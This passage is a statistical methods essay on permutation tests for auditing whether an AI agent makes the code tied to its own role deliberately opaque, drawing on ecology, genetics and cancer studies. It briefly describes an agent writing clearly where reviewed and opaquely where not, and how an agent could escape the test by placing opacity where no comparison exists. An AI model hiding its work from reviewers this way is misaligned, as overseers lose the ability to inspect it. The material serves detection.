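Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 that chance could produce the same patterns. They arranged such data in a table with a row for each species and a column for each island, and put a 1 wherever a species was present. They then shuffled the table, keeping fixed the number of islands each species occupied and the number of species on each island. They concluded that each of Diamond's rules was "tautological, trivial, or a pattern expected were species distributed at random" (quoted in Pascual-García, 2021,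 *Phylogenetic Core Groups*).

Diamond's side objected that competition might have helped to determine the totals. If rivals keep a species off half the islands, the species has a low total because of competition, and every shuffled table inherits that total. Ecologists came to call this kind of error the Narcissus effect. An invented case with two species and four islands shows how completely it can hide a pattern:

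| | Island 1 | Island 2 | Island 3 | Island 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Species B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two species never share an island. If the shuffle keeps both the number of islands per species and the number of species per island, there are six possible tables. All six keep the species apart, so the p-value is 1. If the shuffle keeps only the number of islands per species, there are 36 possible tables, of which six keep the species apart, so the p-value is 1 in 6. With ten islands, five for each species, the p-value would still be 1 under the first shuffle but 1 in 252 under the second.

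The looser shuffle also has a drawback, because it treats a tiny islet and a large island as equally able to support birds. An island's total reflects partly its size, which is a confound, and partly competition, which is the effect, so the stricter shuffle removes both by fixing the total. Researchers still use the stricter shuffle. *Guild Structure in Coral Reef Fishes* applies it to reef fish, with 10,000 random tables for each guild (a group of species that live in similar ways).

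The dispute over the birds has continued too. *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species* (2009), which Diamond co-wrote, counts the islands each pair of species shared and compares that count with the counts in a million random communities. Species in the same genus are more likely to compete, and such pairs were more likely than others to share unusually few islands. Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013), in *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*, counted only pairs that never shared an island although their ranges overlapped. They found few or no such pairs that competition could have influenced, and related and unrelated pairs differed from what was expected in similar ways.

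These results are less contradictory than they seem, since birds can be found together unusually rarely without avoiding each other completely. Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Connor and colleagues also point out that even a true checkerboard can have causes other than competition.

Diamond and Michael Gilpin also objected that most pairs of species would never compete, so testing them all together dilutes any signal from the few that might. This objection changed how ecologists work, and according to Connor and colleagues, it is now standard to test only pairs from the same genus or guild. An audit can have the same problem. If 50 of the 60 role components are one-line settings that nobody could make opaque, an excess of opacity among the other ten may disappear in the total. To avoid this, the auditor can name a core group in advance, under the same rules as for the role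 labels.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. *Can environmental constraints determine random patterns of plant species co-occurrence?* reports simulations in which two opposing processes produce a pattern that looks random. Suppose an agent writes clearly where staff review its work and opaquely where they do not. If the reviewed part of its role has five fewer opaque components than the baseline predicts and the rest has five more, the total will match the baseline.

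### Fitting the baseline without the role components

The rates by stratum absorb some of the effect as well, because they include the role components. Suppose the auditor finds 32 opaque role components, with 1 at low exposure, 5 at middle exposure and 26 at high exposure. The auditor can calculate the rates again from the other 340 components alone:

| Exposure | Role components opaque | Others opaque | Rate among others | Expected role components opaque |
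|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 of 5 | 19 of 195 | 9.7% | 0.5 |
| Middle | 5 of 15 | 25 of 105 | 23.8% | 3.6 |
| High | 26 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 35.0% | 14.0 |
| Total | 32 of 60 | 58 of 340 | | 18.1 |

The baseline falls from 24.25 to 18.1, and the excess rises from 7.75 to 13.9. Most of the difference comes from the high stratum, where half the components are role components, so half of any excess ends up in the rate. If all 80 components in that stratum were role components, the expected count would always equal the observed count, just as every shuffled table of the two bird species was a checkerboard.

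When role components have no excess opacity for the baseline to absorb, the choice of baseline makes little difference. For example, with 25 opaque role components, split 1, 4 and 20 across three groups, the rates from the other components give a baseline of 24.2.

The two excesses are about equally strong evidence of an effect. If role makes no difference, the role components are as informative about the rate as any others, so 24.25 is the right expectation for testing whether there is an effect. 18.1 is better for estimating the size of the effect, but it is less certain because the 35% rate comes from only 40 components. If the analyst recalculates the baseline after every shuffle, as the test requires, the excess has a standard deviation of about 4.9. An excess of 13.9 is then 2.8 standard deviations above zero, almost the same as the 2.7 from the simpler calculation. Dividing 13.9 by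 the earlier standard deviation of 2.83 would give 4.9 standard deviations and greatly exaggerate the evidence.

MutSigCV similarly estimates a gene's background mutation rate from silent mutations and from mutations in nearby DNA that doesn't code for proteins, because neither should reflect an advantage to the tumour. In an audit, non-role components are a less reliable guide to the baseline. If the task script uses a strange format, the modules that exchange data with it may need convoluted code to read that format, which raises the baseline. The auditor can repeat the calculation without the immediate neighbours of role components and see whether the baseline falls.

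### Where the baseline has to extrapolate

Leaving out the role components causes the most trouble among the components that change most often, where there may be no others to fit the baseline to. Suppose that in another system ten role components have had 640 changes each, while no other component has had more than 200. If the odds of being opaque continue to triple with every fourfold increase in changes, each of the ten has a 75% chance of being opaque and the baseline is 7.5. If the share of opaque components levels off at 50%, the baseline is 5. If eight of the ten are opaque, the excess is 0.5 with the first baseline and 3 with the second. Both curves fit the other components equally well, so there is no way to tell from the data which is right.

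The auditor can test how well a formula extrapolates by leaving the busiest of the other components out of the fit. For example, the auditor could fit the formula to components with fewer than 50 changes and predict the opacity of those with 150 to 200. If the formula predicts 50% and the true share is 35%, the auditor has little reason to trust its predictions for 640 changes. An accurate prediction is only mildly reassuring, since the curve could still bend above 200 changes.

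A safer choice is to limit the test to the range where both kinds of component exist and to report how many role components this leaves out. This protects against false alarms but may exclude the most important cases, since the task script is likely to be among the busiest components. An agent could also escape the test by concentrating its opacity in components that have no equivalent elsewhere.

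The last option is to take the baseline from outside the system. *Differential analysis between somatic mutation and germline variation profiles reveals cancer-related genes* does this for tumours by comparing each gene's mutations with its natural variation among people. Its method flagged none of the 372 olfactory receptor genes in 23 of 24 types of cancer, and only one in the other. For an audit, the equivalent baseline would be similar, equally busy components that other people or other agents wrote.

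## Running the permutation test

The baseline for the invented system of 400 components predicts 24.25 opaque components among the 60 role components, and the auditor found 32. The permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a count that high.

### The algorithm

The auditor first chooses a statistic, T, a single number that rises as the evidence for directed opacity gets stronger. The simplest choice is the number of opaque role components. The test then has five steps:

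1. Compute T for the real role labels. Here T = 32.
2. Shuffle the role labels within each stratum, leaving the opacity scores and confounds alone. After every shuffle, 5 low-exposure, 15 middle-exposure and 40 high-exposure components have a role label.
3. Compute T for the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are M shuffles, for example 9,999.
5. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large as the real T) / (1 + M)

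In the invented system about 56 of the 9,999 shuffles reach 32, so p is 57/10,000, or about 0.006.

The formula adds one to the top and bottom because the real labelling is one of the possible arrangements. Without this, an auditor whose shuffles all fell short of the real count would report a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. A larger M makes the p-value vary less between runs. With 999 shuffles, repeated runs on this system would typically give p-values from 0.003 to 0.008, while 9,999 shuffles narrow that to roughly 0.005 to 0.006. Shuffling takes a computer seconds, so there is no reason to keep M small.

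Any statistic gives a valid p-value if the auditor chooses it before seeing how the real role components score, but some statistics are more likely to detect clustering. A count of opaque components treats one that took 76% of the time limit the same as one that nobody finished. The difference in average score between role components and the others in their stratum would preserve that distinction. Subtracting the baseline from the count doesn't change the p-value, because the baseline is 24.25 in every shuffle.

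### Why the test is exact, and how bins break it

A test is exact if its false-positive rate stays at or below the chosen threshold in a system of any size, whatever the distribution of the scores. If the null model holds and the components in each stratum are exchangeable, the real labelling is one more random arrangement, so its T is equally likely to have any rank among all M + 1 values. With 99 shuffles, it has a 5% chance of being among the top five of 100 values, and ties can only raise the p-value.

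Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove this in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* for any statistic and any distribution of scores, as long as the components are independent draws and all components in a group have exactly the same confound values. The second condition is hard to meet because change counts run into the hundreds and outage costs are sums of money, so a bin such as "high exposure" contains many different values.

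Under the null hypothesis, role and opacity are unrelated among components with the same exposure. They can still be related among components in the same bin, as Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*. The busier and quieter halves of the high-exposure stratum were an example.

Narrower bins reduce the problem, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a limit on how bad it can be:

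false-positive rate ≤ α + L × h × √(2n)

α is the threshold, n is the number of components and h is the width of the widest bin. L measures how quickly the chance of being a role component changes with the confound. For 400 components √(2n) is about 28, so L × h has to stay below 0.0018 to keep the excess under five percentage points. Among components with about a 50% chance of being role components, that chance could then vary by only about a quarter of a percentage point within a bin. No audit could use bins that narrow. The limit covers the worst statistic anyone could choose, and a simple count will usually do much better, but three broad strata come with no useful guarantee.

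### Splitting the busiest components by criticality

The 80 high-exposure components show what a broad stratum can hide. Suppose managers' estimates of outage costs divide them into 40 critical components, 26 of them opaque, and 40 others, 14 of them opaque. The role components are mostly critical:

| Stratum | Components | Share opaque | Role components | Expected opaque role components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
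| Low exposure | 200 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Middle exposure | 120 | 25% | 15 | 3.75 |
| High exposure, critical | 40 | 65% | 32 | 20.8 |
| High exposure, not critical | 40 | 35% | 8 | 2.8 |
| Total | 400 | | 60 | 27.85 |

The expected total rises from 24.25 to 27.85 and the standard deviation falls from 2.83 to 2.43. The 32 opaque role components are now 1.7 standard deviations above expectation instead of 2.7, and the p-value rises from about 0.006 to about 0.07. The components, scores and labels are unchanged. The result differs because the first version of the test counted opacity associated with criticality as associated with role.

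The second answer is better only if criticality is a confounder here and not a mediator.

The split also reveals poor overlap. Only 8 of the 40 critical components are not role components, so every shuffle gives role labels to between 18 and all 26 of the opaque ones, with an expected count of 20.8. Even if all eight comparison components were clear, the excess in this stratum could not be more than 5.2. An estimate of the effect's size is even less reliable. If the auditor takes the baseline rate from the eight alone, each of them stands in for four role components, so changing one borderline score moves the baseline count by four.

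Each additional confound makes the strata smaller. D'Haultfœuille and Tuvaandorj (2022), in *A Robust Permutation Test for Subvector Inference in Linear Regressions*, simulated samples of 100 observations in which each confound was a small whole number, averaging one. One confound produced about 5 strata, the largest with about 40 observations, while three produced about 42 strata, the largest with about 8. With around nine confounds, every observation was alone in its stratum, so there was nothing to shuffle.

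They suggest an approximate solution that combines the confounds into one number and bins components by it. In an audit, that number could be the opacity that a regression predicts from exposure, usage and criticality, so the auditor would shuffle labels among components with similar predictions. In their simulations, this version's false-positive rate was somewhat distorted, but in some settings it still did better than the standard alternatives. They leave open whether it is valid in large samples.

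### Why every test needs an assumption

A better test can't remove the trade-off between wide and narrow bins. Shah and Peters proved that if the confounds are continuous, any test that keeps its false-positive rate at 5% in every possible case without directed opacity has at most a 5% chance of detecting it in any case where it is present. Such a test is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

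Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that can be applied to an audit of a system in which role really does raise opacity. An auditor could draw ten million components from the system and treat them as an entire population. No two have exactly the same exposure, so exposure alone determines both role and opacity within this population. Once a component's exposure is known, its role adds no information about its opacity, so the null hypothesis is true. The test is therefore allowed to raise an alarm in at most 5% of samples from this population.

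A random sample of 400 from the ten million is almost the same as a fresh sample from the original system. The two can differ only if the same component is drawn twice, and the chance of that is at most 400 × 399 / (2 × 10,000,000), or 0.8%. So the test raises an alarm in at most 5.8% of samples from the original system, where directed opacity is real. A larger imaginary population brings this bound arbitrarily close to 5%.

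In the imaginary population, a component with 141 changes might be an opaque role component while one with 142 is neither, with no pattern to it. This is unrealistic for software, but a test that is valid for every possible population must be valid for this one too. A useful test must assume something that excludes such cases, and the auditor should state that assumption. The binned shuffle assumes that the chance of being a role component changes gradually with the confounds. Other tests rely on a model of role or a model of opacity.

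### Moving labels according to a model of role

The conditional randomization test, which Candès and colleagues proposed, uses a model, Q, that gives each component i a probability p_i of being a role component, based on its confounds. An auditor could estimate these probabilities with a logistic regression of role on exposure, usage and criticality. The test then relabels every component independently, assigning "role" with probability p_i, computes T, and repeats this M times. The formula for the p-value stays the same. The number of role components varies between draws, so one draw might have 54 and the next 65.

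Berrett and colleagues' conditional permutation test keeps the number of role labels at 60 and moves them with unequal probabilities. The chance of each arrangement is proportional to the product of p_i over the components with a role label and 1 − p_i over the rest. There are far too many arrangements to list, so the test reaches them through swaps. If component i has a role label and component j does not, the odds of swapping their labels are:

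odds = p_j × (1 − p_i) / (p_i × (1 − p_j))

In the invented system, 32 of the 40 critical high-exposure components are role components, so p_i = 0.8 for any of them. Of the other 40 high-exposure components, 8 are role components, so p_j = 0.2. The odds of a swap that moves a role label from i to j are (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.0625, a probability of about 0.06. A swap in the opposite direction has a probability of about 0.94, and two components with equal probabilities swap half the time. Labels can therefore move between unlike components at a realistic rate, whereas a stratified shuffle keeps them within their stratum.

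The sampler works like this:

1. Starting from the real labels, divide the components at random into 200 pairs and decide on a swap for each pair, using the odds above. Do 50 rounds of this, with new pairs each time. Call the resulting arrangement the hub.
2. Starting from the hub, do another 50 rounds to produce one shuffled labelling.
3. Go back to the hub and repeat step 2 until there are M shuffled labellings.

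The real labelling and the shuffled ones are each 50 rounds from the hub, so the test can treat them alike. If Q is correct, this makes the test exact even when 50 rounds are too few to mix the labels well. Poor mixing leaves the shuffles too similar to the real labels, which reduces the test's power.

Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, describe another drawback of using a hub. When labels mix slowly, the p-value depends on where the hub lands, so two runs on the same data can disagree no matter how large M is. They prove that an auditor can skip the hub and start every shuffle from the real labels, with a false-positive rate of up to 2α. This requires an even number of rounds and a reversible sampler, meaning one that behaves the same forwards and backwards. The swap sampler is reversible, so the guarantee would hold for 50 rounds but not for 51. In their demonstration,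 short runs with an odd number of steps gave far too many false positives.

The raw count of opaque role components is a poor statistic for both model-based tests. Some arrangements put more labels on busy components than others do, which changes the count for a reason unrelated to role. A better statistic is each component's score minus its predicted opacity, summed over the role components.

### When the model of role is wrong

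Q will never be exactly right. Berrett and colleagues show that, for both tests,

false-positive rate ≤ α + d

where d is the total variation distance between the labels that Q generates and those that the true process generates. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. The distance covers all the labels together, so small errors add up. If the true chance is 50% for each of 400 components and Q puts it at 51%, d could be as large as 0.2, and the guarantee weakens from 5% to 25%.

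This is also a worst case, and the conditional permutation test is less vulnerable to it. If Q doubles every component's true odds of being a role component, the doubling cancels in the swap odds and the test is unaffected. With the same Q, the conditional randomization test would assign too many role labels.

Berrett and colleagues checked this in simulations with 20 confounds and no real effect, using a straight-line model where the true relation was curved. As the curvature grew, both tests exceeded the 5% rate by more, but in many cases the permutation version exceeded it by much less. The permutation version had slightly lower power in simulations with a real effect, which seems acceptable given the protection.

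They also applied both tests to bicycle hire records from Washington, D.C., to see whether ride length depends on the type of customer once route and time of day are fixed. They fitted the model of ride length to 149,912 weekday rides from September and November 2011 and tested 7,346 rides from October. For customer type (member or casual), both tests gave p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 shuffles. For the date, the p-values were 0.11 and 0.13, and for the day of the week both were about 0.20. The true answers are unknown, so the tests' close agreement is not evidence that either is right.

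Before testing, they dropped every ride for which the other months had too few rides on the same route at a similar time. An auditor should do something similar, because poor overlap doesn't show in the test results. If p_i is 0.99 and p_j is 0.2, the odds of a swap are about 1 in 400, so component i keeps its label in nearly every shuffle and contributes almost nothing to the test. The auditor should report how many role components rarely change labels.

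### Why role is easier to model than opacity

These tests suit an audit because you can fit a model of role with only role labels and confounds, which are much easier to record than timed opacity scores. Berrett and colleagues mention the same imbalance in genetics, where genomes are plentiful but finding out who has a disease is expensive.

Suppose an organisation has 4,000 components, 400 of them role components. The auditor records role and confounds for all of them but has time to score only 400. A random sample would contain only about 40 role components. The auditor can instead score 200 role components and 200 others, and fit Q to the remaining 3,600. Role components are then much more common in the scored group than in the group used for fitting. But if the auditor picks at random within each kind, this multiplies every component's odds of being a role component by the same factor,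 so the conditional permutation test needs no correction.

It is less clear whether a separate sample of 3,600 is large enough. In theory, it should be much larger than the scored sample multiplied by the number of coefficients in the model, which comes to 1,600 with three confounds and a constant. But in simulations with 50 observations in the test, the false-positive rate was already close to 5% once the separate sample had more than 50.

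If the auditor has no unscored components to spare, they can fit Q to the same components that the test uses, but the guarantee does not cover this. In Berrett and colleagues' simulations, reusing the data this way made the test somewhat too cautious in small samples, and they had not worked out why.

### Shuffling what the confounds leave unexplained

An older method, from Freedman and Lane in 1983, models opacity instead of role. The auditor fits a regression that predicts opacity from the confounds and keeps the residuals, which are the differences between the real and predicted scores. For each shuffle, the auditor randomly reassigns the residuals among the components and adds them to the predictions to create new scores. The auditor then refits the regression to these scores with role included, and records how strongly role appears to matter. Comparing the real result with the shuffled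 ones gives the p-value.

This method uses every component, handles continuous confounds and needs only ordinary regression software. But it treats residuals as interchangeable across the whole system, and with yes-or-no scores they aren't. A low-exposure component in the invented system has a predicted value of 0.10, so its residual is 0.90 if it is opaque. Adding that to the prediction of 0.50 for a high-exposure component gives 1.40, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. Residuals also vary less at low exposure than at high exposure, where most role components are, so mixing them can make chance variation among the role components look smaller than it is. The method is better suited to the full timing scores, where the auditor can check whether the spread is similar at all levels.

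D'Haultfœuille and Tuvaandorj compared a stratified shuffle with DiCiccio and Romano's partial correlation test, which is closely related to this method. The partial correlation test becomes accurate in large samples but is not exact in small ones. With three confounds and fewer than 500 observations, it had more power than the stratified shuffle, because so many strata held a single observation. In a harder simulation, where the spread of the outcome depended on the confounds, the stratified shuffle was the only exact test and generally had more power.

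D'Haultfœuille and Tuvaandorj also tried a case in which no test was exact, because the spread of the outcome depended on the variable of interest. In an audit, this would happen if role components were no more opaque on average than other components but varied more in opacity. A plain shuffle can then report directed opacity, because its null hypothesis is that the whole distribution is the same, including the spread. They reduce the problem by dividing the statistic by an estimate of its spread that allows for such differences. At a 5% threshold, the false positive rate then averaged 6.6% for their stratified test and 5.7% for the partial correlation test, compared with 62.8% for the ordinary regression test.

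### Shuffles that allow only some moves

Fixed bins can put components with 99 and 101 changes in different strata while those with 101 and 300 share one. An auditor could avoid this by dropping the bins and letting a label move only to a component whose exposure is within, say, 20 changes of its current component's, but this can make the p-value invalid. A label can move from 100 changes to 115 and from 115 to 130, but not directly from 100 to 130. The set of allowed shuffles therefore depends on the starting labelling, so the real labelling is no longer a typical member of it.

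Barber and Ramdas construct an extreme case in which one item is close to all the others, and the others are close only to it, so the only allowed moves are swaps with the central item. They choose a statistic that changes sign with every swap. Whenever the real value is positive, it exceeds every shuffled value, and with 100 items p is then 0.01. When the null hypothesis is true, this happens in about 18% of samples, but in a valid test it would happen in at most 1%. Nobody would choose that statistic for an audit, but the example shows that these shuffles don't guarantee a valid test in general.

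They fix this by applying two random shuffles in a row, each limited to half the distance, which lowers the false-positive rate to at most 2α. This helps an auditor less than it seems to, because the proof assumes that under the null hypothesis the outcome is unrelated to both the variable of interest and the feature that limits the moves. In an audit that feature is exposure, which does affect opacity, so the error from mixing unequal components is added to the 2α.

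Discarding shuffles causes similar problems. If 32 of 40 critical components are role components, at least 24 of the 32 keep their role label in every shuffle, so an auditor may want to keep only the shuffles that look well mixed. Researchers comparing two equal groups have tried this by using only balanced permutations, which swap exactly half of each group. Barber and Ramdas note that this can dramatically raise the false-positive rate. They prove that the rate is at most roughly 2α, but expect that p-values much below 1/n may be meaningless.

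### Why the shuffles do not measure confounding

An auditor may also want to say how much of the raw excess comes from exposure. If 32 role components are opaque, a natural split would attribute 10.75 (the gap between the overall-rate and stratified baselines) to exposure and the remaining 7.75 to role.

Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, show that this is wrong whenever role has an effect of its own. Some of them had used shuffles this way in earlier work on detecting Parkinson's disease from phone sensors, with age as the confounder. In a simple linear model with all variables on a common scale, the association that remains after shuffling averages

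e × c + r × c²

where e is the effect of exposure on opacity, c is the link between exposure and role, and r is the effect of role on opacity. Exposure's own contribution is only e × c. The second term appears because many busy components are role components, so part of the effect of role looks like an effect of being busy. If e is 0.3, c is 0.5 and r is 0.4, exposure really contributes 0.15, but the shuffles average 0.25.

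The same leak explains why the baseline fell from 24.25 to 18.1 when the auditor fitted it without the role components. The p-value is still valid because it is calculated assuming r is zero.

### Choosing a method

The stratified shuffle is the best first test for most audits because an outsider can check it with a spreadsheet. If the confounds are too many or too finely graded to stratify, the conditional permutation test is the strongest alternative, as long as auditors can defend their model of how role depends on the confounds.

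| Situation | Method | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few levels describe the confounds well, and each contains plenty of both kinds of component | Stratified shuffle | Components in a stratum are exchangeable | Differences within a stratum cause false positives |
| The confounds create too many small strata | Shuffle within bins of predicted opacity | Components with similar predictions are nearly exchangeable | No proof that it is valid |
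| The confounds are continuous, and many unscored components have known roles | Conditional permutation test | The model of role is nearly right, apart from a constant factor in the odds | Small errors in the model add up |
| As above, and the model also predicts the right number of role components | Conditional randomization test | The model of role is nearly right in every respect | Slightly more power, but less protection if the model is wrong |
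| Opacity is a numerical score with a similar spread at all levels of the confounds | Shuffled residuals | The regression has the right shape and the sample is large | Not exact in small samples |
| Almost no other components resemble the role components | No shuffle within the system; use a baseline from outside it | The outside work is comparable | Needs data on other people's or agents' work |

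## Allowing for components that resemble their neighbours

Under the stratified shuffle, the count of 32 opaque role components was 2.7 standard deviations above the baseline, with a p-value of about 0.006. That calculation treats the 60 role components as independent, but in real systems components tend to resemble their neighbours. Sixty similar components can carry much less information than 60 independent ones, and the p-value comes out too small.

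### Why opacity comes in patches

One author often writes a whole directory, and if an agent wrote it using one version of its model, the code will probably show the same coding habits throughout. Copying also spreads opacity, since ten connectors copied from one awkward connector are all awkward. Dependencies spread it as well, for example when one module's strange format complicates every module that reads it.

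An organisation is also likely to keep the agent's role components, such as its prompts, tool definitions and task script, in one or two directories, because the same people set them up in the same month. If those people were in a hurry, 20 role components may be opaque for that one reason, but a free shuffle treats them as 20 independent cases.

A free shuffle scatters the role labels across a stratum, so they fall on a few components in each patch, and the opaque and clear patches roughly cancel out. The real labels sit together, so they fall mostly on opaque patches, or mostly on clear ones, far more often than the scattered labels do. The shuffled counts therefore vary too little, which makes an ordinary coincidence look rare.

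### How much the variance grows

Suppose the 400 invented components sit in 80 directories of five. The components in a directory all have the same level of exposure, and either all or none of them are role components, so the 60 role components fill 12 directories. Suppose also that, among components with the same exposure, the opacities of two components in the same directory have a correlation of 0.3.

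Let v be the variance of one component's opacity. The total for five independent components has a variance of 5v. With the correlation, each of the ten pairs in a directory adds another 2 × 0.3v, which brings the variance to 11v, or 2.2 times as much. In general:

variance factor = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the number of components in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. Here the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard deviation grows by the square root of that, from 2.83 to about 4.2, so the excess of 7.75 opaque components is about 1.8 standard deviations instead of 2.7. The p-value rises from 0.006 to roughly 0.04. Put another way, the 60 role components are worth about 27 independent ones.

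The factor increases with group size. If directories hold 20 components and the correlation is the same, the factor is 6.7 and the same excess is only 1.1 standard deviations.

The inflation also depends on how the role labels fall. If ρ_R is the correlation of role labels within groups and ρ_Y that of opacity, the factor becomes:

variance factor = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ_Y × ρ_R

When role labels cover whole groups, ρ_R = 1 and the factor is again 2.2. When labels are scattered at random, ρ_R is close to 0, and a free shuffle is fine however strongly opacity clusters within groups. If every directory of five held exactly one role component, ρ_R would be −0.25 and the factor 0.7, so a free shuffle would make the test slightly too conservative.

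### How patchy an agent's work is

The value of 0.3 is invented, and the closest real evidence concerns waiting times, not opacity. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how long pull requests in public GitHub repositories took to reach a merge or a closure. To see what he estimated, imagine one repository that resolves three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another that takes 20, 40 and 80. On a logarithmic scale, most of the variation lies between the two repositories. The share that does so is the intraclass correlation:

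ICC = variance between repositories / (variance between + variance within)

This share is also the correlation between two pull requests from the same repository, so it serves as ρ in the formula above.

Russo found an ICC of 0.39 for agents' pull requests across 392 repositories, even after allowing for the change itself, the agent that made it, and the repository's popularity, language, activity, size and age. The estimate is not very precise, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.52, and leaving out one particular repository lowers it to 0.31.

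He then compared agents with people in 280 repositories that had enough pull requests from both. The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18), while the variance within repositories was somewhat smaller. The ICC was 0.30 for agents and 0.17 for people. In groups of five, those values would inflate the variance by factors of 2.2 and 1.7. If opacity behaves like waiting time, an auditor who took ρ from studies of human work could therefore underestimate the inflation.

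That condition is doubtful, because waiting time depends on reviewers and automatic merges as well as on the code. In addition, 285 of the 392 repositories had pull requests from only one of the five agents in the data, so some of the apparent difference between repositories may be a difference between agents that the model could not separate.

One of Russo's checks makes the result more relevant to opacity. He repeated the comparison on the number of lines changed, which a pull request's author settles before any reviewer sees it. The agents' ICC was again higher, by 0.10. This weakens the case that review alone explains the gap in waiting times, but it suggests that the content of agents' work also varies more between repositories than that of people's work.

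### Shuffling whole groups

The most direct remedy is to move role labels in the same patches in which they really occur:

1. Divide the components into groups by directory, template, author and version history, without looking at the opacity scores.
2. Sort the groups into strata with similar confounds and similar sizes.
3. Within each stratum, shuffle the role labels between groups, so that all the labels in a group move together.
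4. Count the opaque role components after each shuffle, and compute the p-value with the same formula as before.

The auditor doesn't need to estimate ρ, because the opacity scores stay in place and any patches of similar scores are preserved. In the invented system, role components fill 1 of the 40 directories with low exposure, 3 of the 24 with middle exposure and 8 of the 16 with high exposure. The role labels can be placed in about a billion ways that keep these counts, which is more than enough for a permutation test.

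Some directories will contain both role and non-role components. If three of the five components in a directory have role labels, the shuffle moves that pattern of labels to another directory as a unit. This works only between directories of equal size, and real directories are rarely the same size. If directories are matched only roughly by size, the number of role components changes slightly between shuffles, so the auditor should use the excess over the baseline as the statistic instead of the raw count.

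The auditor has to judge how large the groups should be. If two directories come from one template and the auditor treats them as separate groups, the p-value is still too small. Merging them is safer, but each merger leaves fewer groups to shuffle.

### When there are few groups

Suppose an auditor tests only the stratum of 80 high-exposure components, which sit in four repositories of 20, and the 40 role components fill two of those repositories. There are six ways to assign the role label to two of the four repositories, so the p-value cannot go below 1 in 6, or 0.17, however opaque the role components are. Running 9,999 shuffles doesn't help, because they only repeat the same six arrangements.

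| Groups with role components | Groups in all | Arrangements | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 6 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 8 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 10 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 16 | 12,870 | 0.00008 |

With six groups, the p-value can be as low as 0.05, but only if the three role groups are the three most opaque. An auditor should count the possible arrangements before paying anyone to score opacity, because scoring takes several hundred hours, which are wasted if the test can't reach its significance threshold.

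Splitting repositories into directories raises the number of arrangements, but the original problem returns if the directories in a repository resemble one another. Combining deployments is a better solution. If four organisations use the same agent and each has role components in two of four similar repositories, the auditor can shuffle separately within each organisation and add up the excesses. That gives 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 arrangements and a smallest possible p-value of about 0.0008. The result applies to the agent's habits across the four organisations and doesn't show whether any one organisation's system is affected.

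### Shuffling within repositories

If the same 40 role components had been split ten to each of the four repositories, the auditor could have shuffled labels inside each repository. Each repository allows 184,756 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value would no longer be a concern. This shuffle holds fixed everything the components in a repository share, such as its age, its review rules and the people who set it up.

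Russo also recommends comparing agents within the same repository, because only that separates differences between agents from differences between repositories. Only 107 of his 392 repositories had more than one agent, so this approach would exclude most of the data. An audit would also lose the data from any repository that contains only role components.

Groups of similar components within a repository can still make the test misleading. If all ten role components come from one template, the auditor should shuffle whole directories within the repository instead of single files.

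This shuffle can also hide directed opacity. Suppose an agent makes a whole repository hard to follow because its task script is there. The comparison components in that repository are just as opaque as the role components, so the difference disappears. A whole-group shuffle could still detect the directed opacity if there were enough repositories. Where the labels allow both shuffles, it makes sense to run both and name the main one in advance.

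### Why adjusting for distance is not enough

Treating location as one more confound does not work. In such a test, the auditor would measure how far apart components lie in the directory tree, adjust for that distance, and then shuffle freely. Ecologists and geneticists relied on a flawed test of this kind for many years.

The Mantel test uses two measurements from each site, such as elevation and infection rate. For every pair of sites, the analyst multiplies the difference in elevation by the difference in infection rate, then adds up the products across all pairs. The analyst then shuffles one measurement across the sites many times and checks how often the total is at least as large as the real one. A "partial" version first uses linear regression to remove the part of each difference that geographical distance predicts.

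Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of unrelated measurements that each varied smoothly over a map. In their smoothest setting, the correlation between two sites fell to 37% at a distance of 0.7 times the width of the map. With 50 sites, Mantel tests that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 25% to 40% of the time. With 200 sites, the rate reached 55%. The partial Mantel test was nearly as bad as the simple one, and four ways of shuffling the data for it gave practically identical results.

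Guillot and Rousset also tested a more realistic case. They took the real elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon and simulated an infection that was unrelated to elevation but as patchy as a real one in the same area. The false-positive rate was 27.5%.

The test fails because shuffling a measurement across sites breaks up its patches as well as its link with the other measurement, which is the only thing it was meant to break. Each shuffled pair has one smooth map and one scrambled map, and these line up by chance much less often than the two smooth maps in the real pair. Adjusting for distance doesn't fix this, because a straight line through the distances captures little of an irregular pattern of patches. Guillot and Rousset conclude that the shuffle is safe for two varying measurements only if at least one of them has no patches, which agrees with the formula for the variance factor.

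A well-known review had declared these tests valid on the basis of simulations. Guillot and Rousset reply that the simulated data must have had no patches or very small ones. Another study offered reassurance by reporting that the average correlation was close to zero for unrelated data. In Guillot and Rousset's own worst case the average was also close to zero, at 0.005, but the spread around it was far wider than the shuffles implied. An auditor who checks only that the shuffled excess averages zero could make the same mistake.

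*Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially‐constrained permutation procedure* (2019) repeats the finding about inflated error rates and proposes a shuffle that takes location into account.

### Rewiring the network of calls

An auditor can also leave the labels and scores alone and shuffle the calls between components. The auditor picks two calls at random, say from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their ends, so that A calls D and C calls B. After many swaps, each component still has the same number of callers and makes the same number of calls, but its partners are random. This null model therefore preserves each component's degree, which is the number of links it has.

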